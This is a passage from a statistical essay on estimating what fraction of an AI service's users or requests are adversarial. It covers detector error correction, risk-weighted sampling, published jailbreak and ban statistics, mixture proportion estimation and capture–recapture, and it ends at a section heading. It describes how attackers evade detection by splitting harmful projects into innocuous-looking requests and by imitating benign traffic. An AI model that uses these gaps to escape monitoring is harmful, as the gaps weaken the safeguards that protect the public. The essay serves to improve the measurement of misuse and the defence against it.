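When ε is tiny, uncertainty about the detector's sensitivity adds almost nothing to the variance of the estimate because it is multiplied by ε², while uncertainty about specificity is multiplied by (1 − ε)² and counts almost in full. If the company screens a million requests and measures the detector's error rates on 200 adversarial and 30,000 benign ones, uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 97% of the variance. The standard error of the estimate is then about 0.00023, more than twice the true ε.

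### Checking the flags by hand

Checking a sample of the flags usually takes less work. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen flagged requests, they should find about 74 adversarial ones. Since 7.4% of flags are correct and 0.108% of requests are flagged, about 0.008% of all requests are both adversarial and flagged. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives 0.01% again. The sampling error is about 22% of the estimate, and the company does not need to know the detector's specificity.

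Reviewers' errors matter, but much less than they would in a sample of all traffic. A reviewer who wrongly judges 1 in 100 benign requests to be adversarial would add about 9 false cases to the 74 real ones among the flagged requests. The same reviewer reading a million unfiltered requests would add about 10,000 to 100 real ones.

Such error rates are realistic. Dobi and colleagues compared single human reviewers with a majority vote of three, using test items that experts had labelled. In one policy area, the vote reduced the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points. Single reviewers must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the acceptable items, although test items may be harder than ordinary ones.

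Reviewing flagged requests does not measure the detector's sensitivity, because the review leaves out the adversarial requests that the detector missed. A company can test the detector on known attacks, but real attackers may use others. It can also review a sample of unflagged requests, but in the example only about 1 in 50,000 of these is adversarial, so reviewers would have to read hundreds of thousands to find a handful. The estimate still omits adversaries whom no detector or reviewer can tell from benign users.

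A study of road accidents shows that the full procedure can work at a prevalence of about 0.1%. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, looked for mentions of a pregnant person in all 5,018,079 crash reports that Texas police wrote from 2017 to 2025. A search for word patterns flagged 6,840 reports, and a language model confirmed 5,333 of them. To find out what the search had missed, Rafe and Das also had the model read 499,306 of the unflagged reports. They then had people check a sample of the model's answers and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, which gave an estimate of 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

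The interval is narrow largely because the model made almost no errors in the checked sample. A crash report either mentions a pregnancy or doesn't, so the model had an easier task than judging whether someone is adversarial. Rafe and Das also stress that they counted only what officers wrote down. They calculated from birth statistics that the reports documented at most 3.09% of the pregnant drivers expected in crashes in any year. A company could likewise count the requests that look adversarial very accurately and still miss most of the adversarial ones.

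### Sampling where violations are likely

Dobi and colleagues developed a way to find more policy violations with the same number of labels. Their system has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year, measuring the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy.

Each day the system randomly samples items, with each item's chance of selection proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. A language model labels the sampled items using an expert-reviewed policy description. The final estimate weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the risk score affects which items the system checks but does not bias the result.

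A company could do the same with requests. Suppose a risk score flags 10,000 of a million requests, and these contain 80 of the 100 adversarial ones. The company checks 5,000 requests chosen at random from the high-risk group and 5,000 from the other 990,000. It can expect to find 40 adversarial requests in the first sample, compared with only one in a simple random sample of 10,000 from all requests. Each checked high-risk request represents 2 requests, and each checked low-risk request represents 198.

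The method is right on average, but the low-risk group can make a single estimate very inaccurate, even though attacks there are rare. Most of the time the company finds no adversarial requests in its sample of that group and estimates a total of about 80. About one time in ten it finds one, and the estimate jumps to about 278. Even when the sample contains none, the 95% upper confidence bound for the whole low-risk group is 590 adversarial requests.

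Dobi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules. Using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46% compared with sampling by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the sample was so concentrated on high-risk items that a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

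In three policy areas at Pinterest, the method increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system could typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in weekly prevalence. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can check the method only on simulated data.

Better sampling does not remove labelling errors. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the language model catches 90% of violating content but wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content, then about half of what it marks is acceptable and the measured prevalence is about 90% too high. The Pinterest system normally reports the uncorrected figure, and Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. By that rule, a company with ε = 0.0001 could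 skip the correction only if its labeller wrongly marked fewer than about 1 benign request in 100,000.

They also warn against measuring the labeller's error rates on whatever labelled examples are convenient. If the labeller makes more mistakes on popular or risky content, error rates from an ordinary test set will be wrong for the stream of views. They recommend having people check a random part of the same weighted sample instead. This advice applies even more strongly to adversarial use, because published attack prompts are convenient test cases but may differ greatly from what attackers send.

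### When the detector is silent

The correction fails when the detector flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) generated 100 test conversations for an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all of them, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flag rate of zero, the numerator of the formula is specificity − 1, which cannot be above zero, so the corrected estimate is zero defects.

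The gate raised no alarms because its developers had set it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded the conversations and recorded a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but the gate did not use its notes. These were mistakes by an agent rather than attacks by users, but a company could make the same error by counting only the misuse that triggers a ban and ignoring its classifiers' warnings.

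Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero from such a gate cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. This is right if the gate's sensitivity may be zero, but zero flags can bound the true rate when the company has good evidence that the gate works. If the gate flags none of a million independent requests, the flag rate is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. If its sensitivity is at least 0.8, ε is then at most about 4 in a million.

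The correction can be very large when a weak detector flags something. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity between 0.95 and 1, a flag rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 33% and 50%. They treat this only as an illustration, partly because their sensitivity figure counts recurring patterns of defects, while the flag rate would count conversations.

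### Reusing old error rates

Measuring a detector's errors is expensive, so a company may want to do it once and reuse the results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can produce badly wrong estimates. The paper studies language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct, which involves the same formula. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. Dividing by J makes any error in the numerator a quarter larger when J is 0.8 and ten times as large when J is 0.1.

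In one test on biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's J was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates wrongly put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind.

A change in benign use between two periods can also look like a change in the adversarial fraction. If the detector's specificity falls from 0.999 to 0.9988 because many benign users have started asking about computer security, and ε stays at 0.0001, the flag rate rises from 0.108% to 0.128%. With the old specificity, the formula gives an adversarial fraction of 0.00035, so the company would report that the fraction had more than tripled even though it had not changed.

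Fiedler found that another estimator, PPI++, works better with weak judges. It starts from the prevalence in a labelled sample of the same population and uses the judge's verdicts on a larger unlabelled sample only to refine that figure. PPI++ helps little when adversarial use is rare. If ε is 0.0001, a labelled random sample of 10,000 requests would contain one adversarial request on average, and the detector in the earlier example would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 6%.

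His more general advice seems sound for any estimate of ε. Anyone who publishes one should report the sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, explain where the labelled cases came from, and make a weaker claim if J is low or the error rates may have changed.

### What public chat logs show

Outside researchers cannot sample a company's traffic, but they can study public collections of conversations with language models. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined six collections with 2,224,629 conversations in total. They classified 36,288 as successful jailbreaks and 73,941 as unsuccessful ones, together about 5% of the total.

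That 5% is not an estimate of ε. Creo and colleagues used automatic toxicity scores and ignored users' intent, because intent is hard to measure in such data. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's text scored above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did. An angry customer who swears at the assistant could therefore count as a jailbreaker, while someone who politely asks for help with a poison might not. They also did not correct for classifier errors, and a specificity of 0.95 would produce the whole 5% even with no adversarial users.

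The sources are also unusual. Two of the collections, with about 78,000 conversations, come from participants at the hacker convention DEF CON. Another 91,000 conversations come from ShareGPT, a site that encouraged people to post their wildest conversations. Creo and colleagues read samples from these three collections and found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Even at DEF CON, people asked general knowledge questions or tried out the system. This suggests that a conversation's source is a poor basis for labeling it.

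Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, came closer to classifying requests by purpose. They started from WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million conversations, and used three language models to find prompts about digital security and privacy. They found 14,727 among 1.7 million prompts. Two researchers then sorted 450 of these by theme and classed 6.9% as harmful or offensive, such as requests for help with an attack.

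It is tempting to multiply these figures. If 6.9% of 14,727 prompts were harmful, there would be about 1,000 among the 1.7 million, or 0.06%. This calculation fails for several reasons:

- Kim and colleagues took 50 prompts from each of nine topics, whatever the size of the topic, so 6.9% describes the sample and not the 14,727 prompts it came from.
- They had already removed conversations marked as toxic and prompts that began with known jailbreak phrases, which probably took out many adversarial requests.
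- They looked only at security and privacy, so harmful requests about other subjects don't count.

The study also illustrates the problem of false flags at low prevalence. On a validation set of 500 prompts, the classifier had a precision of 0.98, meaning that 98% of the prompts it flagged were about security or privacy. But the researchers had used keywords to find more relevant prompts for this set, and 74 of the 500 were relevant. The reported figures are consistent with one false flag among the other 426. If the classifier wrongly flagged irrelevant prompts at that rate across 1.7 million prompts, about 4,000 of its 14,727 flags would be false, and its precision would be closer to 0.73. The true figure is probably higher, because prompts that contain security keywords are harder to classify than most, but the precision of 0.98 does not apply to the full collection.

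Public logs are a poor guide to the adversarial fraction on a commercial service. An attacker with something to hide has little reason to use a service that publishes its conversations, while free access may attract curious testers. The counts are also of conversations or prompts, not people or accounts. The logs can still show how some people attack models and phrase their requests.

### What ban counts measure

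Companies that run AI models have far better data, and some publish part of it. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans each half-year. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and three editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2025, January 2026 and July 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
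|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These numbers do not give an adversarial fraction, most obviously because Anthropic does not state how many accounts existed or were active in each period. The 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 would be 11.4% of active accounts if there were 100 million, but 2.3% if there were 500 million. Even with the right total, the result would be a share of accounts, not of people or requests.

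The bans also cover behaviour that is not adversarial in the sense used here. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its policy on supported regions. Someone in an unsupported country who only wants help with homework breaks a rule but is not trying to make the model fail or to misuse it.

The two oldest editions mention only the usage policy. Anthropic may have later begun to count more kinds of ban, or it may only have described them more fully. The broader wording was already in place when Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, so the change in wording alone cannot explain the jump to 11.4 million.

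That almost eightfold increase could reflect more users, more attackers, people who open accounts in bulk, or better detection. The published totals aren't enough to separate these causes. Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material show more clearly how detection affects a count. In mid-2025, Anthropic described a system that matched uploads against databases of known images. A year later, it attributed 2,018 of its reports to a classifier that finds images missing from those databases. The older method would have missed these images, however many people uploaded such material.

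Appeals give limited evidence about false bans. The 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026 amount to 0.4% of all bans, but only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If every banned user had appealed and succeeded at the same rate, about 1.2 million bans would have been reversed. The true number of mistaken bans could lie between 42,000 and 1.2 million or outside that range, because benign users may give up or open another account instead of appealing, and attackers may appeal in the hope of a lenient reviewer.

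The success rate of appeals also more than tripled between the last two half-years. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse them. Either change would make the ban counts harder to compare over time. Calculating the specificity of Anthropic's detection would require the number of benign accounts as well as an accurate count of mistaken bans.

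### The 832 banned cyber accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's behaviour to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and assigns the account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact.

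Guru and colleagues chose banned accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques, so the accounts are not a random sample of attackers, or even of banned ones. The selection probably favours people who used the model heavily before Anthropic caught them, since an account banned after one message leaves little to analyse. It also excludes attackers whom Anthropic never caught. The sample can be used to describe what these attackers did, for example that 69% of them used the model to develop tools such as malware, but not to estimate how many attackers there are.

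The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers are moving towards riskier activities, such as working inside a network they have already broken into, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

A change in selection could account for the entire rise. There were about 0.5 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half, and about 1.3 in the second. If Anthropic became about two and a half times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, the share would rise from 33% to 56% even if attackers didn't change. An improvement that large in one year may be unlikely, but the published shares don't rule it out. Anthropic could distinguish the explanations by running its current detectors on stored traffic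 from the first half and checking whether they find more higher-risk accounts than were found at the time.

Case studies are even more selective. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a report on operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. Such cases can improve a detector or suggest attacks to test, but they are unsuitable for estimating a rate because investigators choose them for their importance.

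### Figures from OpenAI

OpenAI's published numbers do not give an adversarial fraction either. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, along with government requests for user data, but not the total number of banned accounts. Like Anthropic's threat reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes particular groups of banned accounts, such as those behind a romance scam probably run from Cambodia.

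The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more systematic reporting, and under it OpenAI publishes counts of its moderation measures in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and that the company counts warnings to users as suspensions. The number of suspensions therefore overstates how many users OpenAI has excluded.

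The threshold for removing an account also affects the estimate. In its 2024 European report, OpenAI said that it closes accounts for very serious violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, or for repeated lesser ones. An automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings first. Someone who tries a few jailbreaks and stops after a warning is adversarial but is not counted among the closed accounts.

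OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives a user count for one service, ChatGPT's search feature, which had an average of about 185.6 million monthly users in the European Union in the six months to September 30, 2026. The company states that this figure is only for legal compliance. It is not a valid denominator for the moderation counts, because those counts cover 2025 and include other services, such as the Sora video generator.

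Usage studies have the opposite problem, because they may leave out adversarial users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* uses a random 0.1% sample of accounts created over several months, which would be a good basis for estimating prevalence if it didn't exclude banned users. An estimate from this sample would cover only adversarial users whom OpenAI had not banned, and it would fall whenever the company banned more of them.

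European figures should become more frequent. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and the stricter rules apply from January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Services in this class must report on moderation twice a year in a standard format, as CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data* explains. More frequent counts of moderation actions will make trends easier to follow but will not show what share of users is adversarial.

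Google has published counts of hostile text on the web, but these measure pages, not users of its models. To estimate ε, a company would have to draw a random sample from all accounts active in a stated period, including those it later banned, and have reviewers judge each one. If 1% of accounts were adversarial, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate ε to within about 20% of its value if the reviewers recognised the adversarial accounts and rarely misjudged benign ones.

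## Why adversaries who look benign escape the estimate

Correcting a flag rate for detector error cannot account for attackers who behave like ordinary customers and never enter the company's records. The adversarial fraction ε may therefore not be identifiable, which means even unlimited data of the kind the company has would not determine it.

### Different fractions behind the same traffic

Suppose the company sorts requests to its assistant into three kinds: questions about orders, questions about products, and requests for another customer's data. Benign users send 90% order questions, 10% product questions and no data requests. In the assistant's actual traffic, the shares are 89.1%, 9.9% and 1%.

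If attackers send only data requests, ε is 1%. But they may also send ordinary questions, perhaps to avoid attention. If they do so half the time, ε is 2%, because for each data request they also send one ordinary question, which the company mistakes for benign use. The table shows other possibilities.

| Adversarial fraction of requests (ε) | Order questions among adversarial requests | Product questions | Data requests |
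|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 88.2% | 9.8% | 2% |
| 100% | 89.1% | 9.9% | 1% |

Every row produces exactly the same traffic, so the traffic can't show which row is correct. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, proved this in general for a known distribution mixed with an unknown one. Even someone who knew both the benign distribution and the mixture perfectly could not rule out the last row, in which every user is adversarial. The company may have good reasons to reject that row, but they must come from outside its traffic data.

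### The smallest fraction that fits

Traffic data do give a lower bound on ε. Let F be the distribution of all traffic. The benign part of the traffic cannot contain more order questions than the whole, and the same is true of every other kind of request. So (1 − ε)P(x) ≤ F(x) for every request x, and 1 − ε can be at most the smallest ratio of F(x) to P(x). That ratio is the maximal proportion of P in F:

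κ(F|P) = the smallest value of F(x)/P(x) over all x that benign users send.

Here the ratios 0.891/0.90 and 0.099/0.10 both equal 0.99, so at most 99% of the traffic is benign and ε is at least 1%. Estimating such a proportion from samples is called mixture proportion estimation.

The lower bound equals the true ε only if the adversarial distribution Q contains no hidden share of P. Statisticians then say that Q is irreducible with respect to P, which means that κ(Q|P) = 0. Roughly, there must be something that benign users do and attackers almost never do. In general,

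smallest fraction that fits = ε × (1 − κ(Q|P)).

If attackers copy benign use in 90% of their requests, the smallest fraction that fits is a tenth of the true one.

Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, consider conditions of this kind reasonable for many classification problems. They give the example of handwriting, where some digits are so clear that nobody could mistake them for another. Unlike people writing digits, attackers may try to be misclassified, and they can send any request that a customer can.

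*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) gives an example of failure that is a closer comparison. A physicist wants to know how much of the radiation reaching a detector comes from a known source such as caesium. Background radiation usually covers a wider range of energies, including all those of the source, so no energy comes from the source alone. Attackers are like the background because their requests can cover everything that benign users send.

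### Whether the hidden requests matter

For some guarantees, the smallest fraction is enough. If attackers send data requests half the time and ε is 2%, their ordinary questions make up 1% of traffic and fail at the benign rate r. The failure probability is 0.98r + 0.01r + 0.01q, where q is now the failure rate on data requests. A population with ε = 1% in which attackers send only data requests has the same failure probability. The company can therefore use 1% in its bound without knowing how many users are attackers.

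This reasoning requires the disguised requests to match benign ones in their full text. If an attacker's question about an order contains wording chosen to confuse the assistant, the assistant fails on it more often than on a customer's question, even though the company puts both in the same category. The argument also assumes that each request does its harm separately and that attackers do not change their behaviour later. A company still needs the true ε if it wants to know how many attackers it has or worries about harm from several requests combined.

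### Bounds from finite samples

In practice, the company has to estimate κ(F|P) from samples. Blanchard and colleagues show that any detector gives a lower bound:

ε ≥ 1 − (share of all requests left unflagged)/(share of benign requests left unflagged).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with the sensitivity set to 1. The detector in the previous section had a specificity of 0.999 and flagged 0.108% of traffic, which gives a bound of about 0.00008. The true ε was 0.0001. The company does not need to know how many attackers the detector misses, because missing some only lowers the bound.

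Sampling error weakens the result. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) addresses a similar problem by giving a lower confidence bound on the share of a benchmark's test questions that a model has already seen. It compares average scores on the audited items, on clean items and on items known to be contaminated, and allows for sampling error in all three. Suppose the company applies this method with the same detector to a million requests from traffic, a million benign requests and 200 known attacks. If ε is 1% and the sample averages match the true ones, the company can be 95% confident that ε is at least 0.54%. If ε is below about 0.4%, the bound is zero. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how rare flags are, so a method designed for rare events would give a tighter bound.

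Using known attacks can also push the calculated lower bound above the true ε, if real attackers trigger the detector more often than those attacks do. Setting the sensitivity to 1 avoids this.

No similar method gives an upper bound. Blanchard and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the distributions, no useful upper confidence bound exists for any finite sample, even if Q is irreducible. The adversarial distribution can always be so close to the benign one that the difference is undetectable in the sample. The theorem has an exception when the set of possible inputs is finite, as with the three kinds of request above. Messages of limited length also form a finite set, but it is too large for the exception to be of much practical use.

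### What a sample of known attackers adds

A company that knows how attackers behave can apply the ratio to them instead. Adversarial requests of any kind cannot outnumber all requests of that kind, so εQ(x) ≤ F(x), and ε is at most κ(F|Q). If data requests make up 1% of all traffic but half of known attackers' requests, ε is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

With clean samples of both groups, the company can calculate ε exactly in the limit of unlimited data. Sanderson and Scott prove that this requires only that P and Q differ. In the notation used here,

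ε = (1 − κ(F|P))/(1 − κ(Q|P)),

which in the example is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. Attackers may copy benign users half the time without spoiling the estimate, provided that the known attackers do so to the same extent as the rest.

That condition is hard to satisfy, because a company learns mostly about the attackers it catches. If the attackers it misses send data requests only a tenth of the time and greatly outnumber the known ones, the true ε is close to 10%. The supposed upper bound of 2%, which holds only for attackers who behave like those in the sample, would then be about five times too low.

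### Independence in place of irreducibility

Some recent work replaces irreducibility with assumptions about how features of the data relate. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) starts from two unlabelled samples that mix the same two groups in different proportions. It assumes that two features are independent within a group. For example, the length of a benign request might be unrelated to the time of day. Mixing the groups usually creates a correlation between the features, even if none exists within either group. The method searches for the weighting of the two samples at which the correlation disappears, which recovers one of the groups.

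Analysts can partly check the independence assumption, which is its advantage, by testing whether the features of a recovered group are independent in held-out data. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, note that analysts generally cannot confirm irreducibility from unlabelled mixtures, because it concerns a component nobody observes.

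The method of Hirose and colleagues can recover both proportions only if it has a suitable pair of features for each group. Attackers who alternate between attacks and ordinary questions could easily make a pair unsuitable. If their attacks tend to be both longer and later at night than their ordinary questions, length and time of day are correlated among attackers, and the company would have to find other features that this behaviour does not link. The method seems better suited to groups that are not trying to resemble each other.

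### Where a clean benign sample could come from

All these bounds require accurate data on benign use. The company could pay people to use the assistant normally, but paid testers may ask different questions from customers, which can make even the lower bound far too high. For example, if 20% of the testers' requests were product questions instead of 10%, the smallest ratio would be 0.099/0.20, and the company would conclude that at least 50.5% of its traffic was adversarial.

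Old accounts with a clean history are another possible source of clean data. *Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing Under Contaminated Likelihoods* (Wei and Varshney, 2014) describes a similar problem in predicting which employees will resign within a year. Current employees are not a clean sample of people who stay, because some are about to leave. Records more than a year old are clean, because by then the employer knows who left. But the employer eventually learns of every resignation, while a successful attacker may never be exposed, so an account with ten quiet years is probably benign but not certain to be.

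Attackers in the benign sample usually lower the estimate of the adversarial fraction, ε. If 0.5% of the sample consists of data requests from attackers, the smallest ratio rises from 0.99 to about 0.995, and the lower bound on ε falls from 1% to about 0.5%. If the sample contains the same share of attackers as the traffic, the bound is zero.

The sample of known attackers may also be impure, because companies ban some benign users by mistake. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) studies this case, in which both samples are contaminated. Physicists face the same problem when they cannot obtain pure samples of neutrons or gamma rays, even in a laboratory. The contamination rates are identifiable if they add up to less than 1 and the two true distributions are mutually irreducible, meaning that neither can be written as a mixture that includes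 the other.

Suppose the company's benign sample contains 89.55% order questions, 9.95% product questions and 0.5% data requests, while the shares among requests from banned accounts are 45%, 5% and 50%. If mutual irreducibility holds, attackers send only data requests and account for 0.5% of the benign sample, and half the requests from banned accounts come from benign users. But the same figures fit a company that never bans anyone by mistake. In that case, attackers send data requests half the time and account for 1% of the benign sample.

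Wei and Varshney drop the irreducibility assumption and calculate the range of contamination rates that fit the data, which always includes zero. They use outside knowledge to narrow this range, then choose the decision rule that performs best in the worst remaining case. This is a cautious way to set a filter, but it does not reveal the true rates.

### Harmful projects split into innocuous requests

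The hardest attackers to count never send a request that looks harmful. They split a harmful project into parts that could each come from a student or a hobbyist. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors recognise such requests. It measured how often a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

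A standard detector scored 71% on jailbreak prompts but only 60% on the parts of divided projects. After training on examples of each, it scored 89% and 76%. The test favoured the detector because its training examples came from the same source as the test cases, whereas a real company would have to recognise projects it had no examples of.

Brown and colleagues got better results by judging users instead of single requests. Their system keeps each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model consider them together. This raised the score from 71% to 86% with the larger of two models and from 76% to 79% with the smaller one. Precision still fell when simulated attackers mixed in many harmless requests.

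The three-kind example shows why it matters whether the company counts accounts or requests. Suppose each account sends 20 requests, and each request from an attacker has an independent 50% chance of being a data request. The chance that an attacker's account contains no data request is 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. The company could then count adversarial accounts almost perfectly, even though half of all adversarial requests look benign. But if half the attackers send only data requests and the other half send none, half the adversarial accounts look benign, even though the overall shares of traffic are the same.

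Judging whole accounts also helps only if a single account contains enough of the attacker's project to look suspicious. An attacker can split the project across several accounts so that each one's history looks ordinary.

### Random audits and outside reports

A random audit can narrow the range of ε if it uses evidence that the traffic does not contain, such as proof of identity or a conversation with the user. It need not cover every kind of request. Zhu and colleagues prove that knowing the benign share of just one kind is enough:

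1 − ε = (benign share of requests of kind x) × F(x)/P(x).

In the example, about 1% of order questions come from attackers if ε is 2%, and none do if ε is 1%. An audit of 300 random order questions that found no attackers would therefore rule out ε = 2% with 95% confidence. If the audit instead established that at least 0.5% of order questions were adversarial, the lower bound on ε would rise from 1% to about 1.5%.

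The auditors have to recognise attackers among the requests that look most innocent, which is difficult. Hirose and colleagues object that the information Zhu's method needs is usually unavailable in practice. If the auditors see only the same text as the detector, 300 clean results may mean only that the attackers deceived both. Auditing a few accounts thoroughly is more useful than checking thousands quickly.

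Outside reports can reveal attackers whose requests gave no warning. Brown and colleagues cite press reports about the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. That person had asked ChatGPT separate factual questions, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb. The case shows that such users exist, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are, because outsiders learn about a user only after visible harm and a successful investigation.

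Outside reports can also test a detector. If police, banks and victims report 50 adversarial accounts and the detector had already found 10 of them, it probably finds about 20% of the kind of attacker that outsiders report. Comparing the two sources can also help estimate how many attackers there are in total.

### Capture–recapture from two detection channels

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A company can estimate its number of adversarial accounts the same way, using two detection channels. Suppose a text classifier finds 400 adversarial accounts and a check for payment fraud finds 300, with 60 in common. The classifier found 60 of the payment check's 300 accounts, or 20%. If it finds 20% of all adversarial accounts, its 400 imply a total of 2,000.

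The same calculation also estimates how many accounts both channels missed. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses it to estimate how many deaths are missing from both official and church records. In our example, 340 accounts appear only in the classifier's list, 240 only in the payment list, and 60 in both, so the estimate of missed accounts is 340 × 240/60 = 1,360. Adding the 640 known accounts gives the same total as before, 2,000.

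The estimate assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that an account found by one is no more likely than other accounts to be found by the second. Careless attackers violate this assumption because they both write obvious prompts and pay with stolen cards. If there are 2,000 careless attackers, adding 8,000 careful ones whom neither channel ever finds doesn't change the lists, so the estimate is still 2,000 when the true total is 10,000.

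Dependence can also vary in strength. The table shows the total for different odds ratios. A ratio of 3 means that the odds of the payment check finding an account are three times as high when the classifier has found it as when it has not.

| Odds ratio between the channels | Accounts that both channels miss | Total adversarial accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 680 | 1,320 |
| 1 (independent) | 1,360 | 2,000 |
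| 3 | 4,080 | 4,720 |
| 10 | 13,600 | 14,240 |

All four rows fit the observed lists perfectly. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) makes the general point that capture–recapture models that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, and that the assumption separating them cannot be tested.

The estimate can also be too high. If the company bans an account as soon as the classifier finds it, the payment check may never flag it. If this cuts the overlap from 60 to 30 and leaves the other figures the same, the estimate doubles to 4,000. The company can avoid this by running both channels on the same stored records. False flags also inflate the estimate. If 200 of the classifier's 400 accounts were benign and none of those were in the overlap, the correct figure would be 1,000.

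Channels are less dependent on each other when they use different evidence. *Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* (2018) applies the overlap formula to people who received false stories, and suggests that results from two platforms are more likely to be independent than results from two methods on one platform. For the same reason, two classifiers that read the same prompts would be a poor choice.

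The company can also make separate estimates for groups with different detection rates. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) requires two lists to be independent only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose the channels find 300 and 200 free accounts with 55 in common, and 100 and 100 paid accounts with 5 in common. The separate estimates are about 1,090 free and 2,000 paid accounts, for a total of about 3,090, whereas pooling the two groups gives an estimate of 2,000. Separate estimates correct for differences between free and paid accounts, but the company can't do the same for differences in how careful attackers are, because it has no record of that.

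A third channel, such as outside reports, would reveal some of the dependence between the other two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. Its hospital data probably depend on the other sources, because the doctors who record a diagnosis often report it elsewhere too. Even with three sources, analysts need an assumption about the cases that all three miss. According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), a common choice is to rule out the highest-order interaction. For the company, this would mean assuming that the classifier and the payment check are as strongly linked among unreported accounts as among reported ones. That is doubtful if the unreported accounts include most of the careful attackers.

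Health researchers sometimes estimate only a lower bound. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* does this for whooping cough because doctors are less likely to test for and report mild cases. Where no suitable assumption exists, *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* advises against giving any estimate. If the company had confirmed each of the 640 accounts, it could still report them as a minimum, equal to 0.064% of a million accounts. But a mixed guarantee needs an upper limit on ε, which a minimum cannot provide.

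## Limiting the fraction through identity checks and account costs

A company may be able to enforce an upper limit on the adversarial fraction ε even if it cannot measure one. If every account costs an attacker money or requires proof of a separate identity, the attacker's budget limits how many accounts they can hold. This works even against attackers whose requests look benign.

### One person with many accounts

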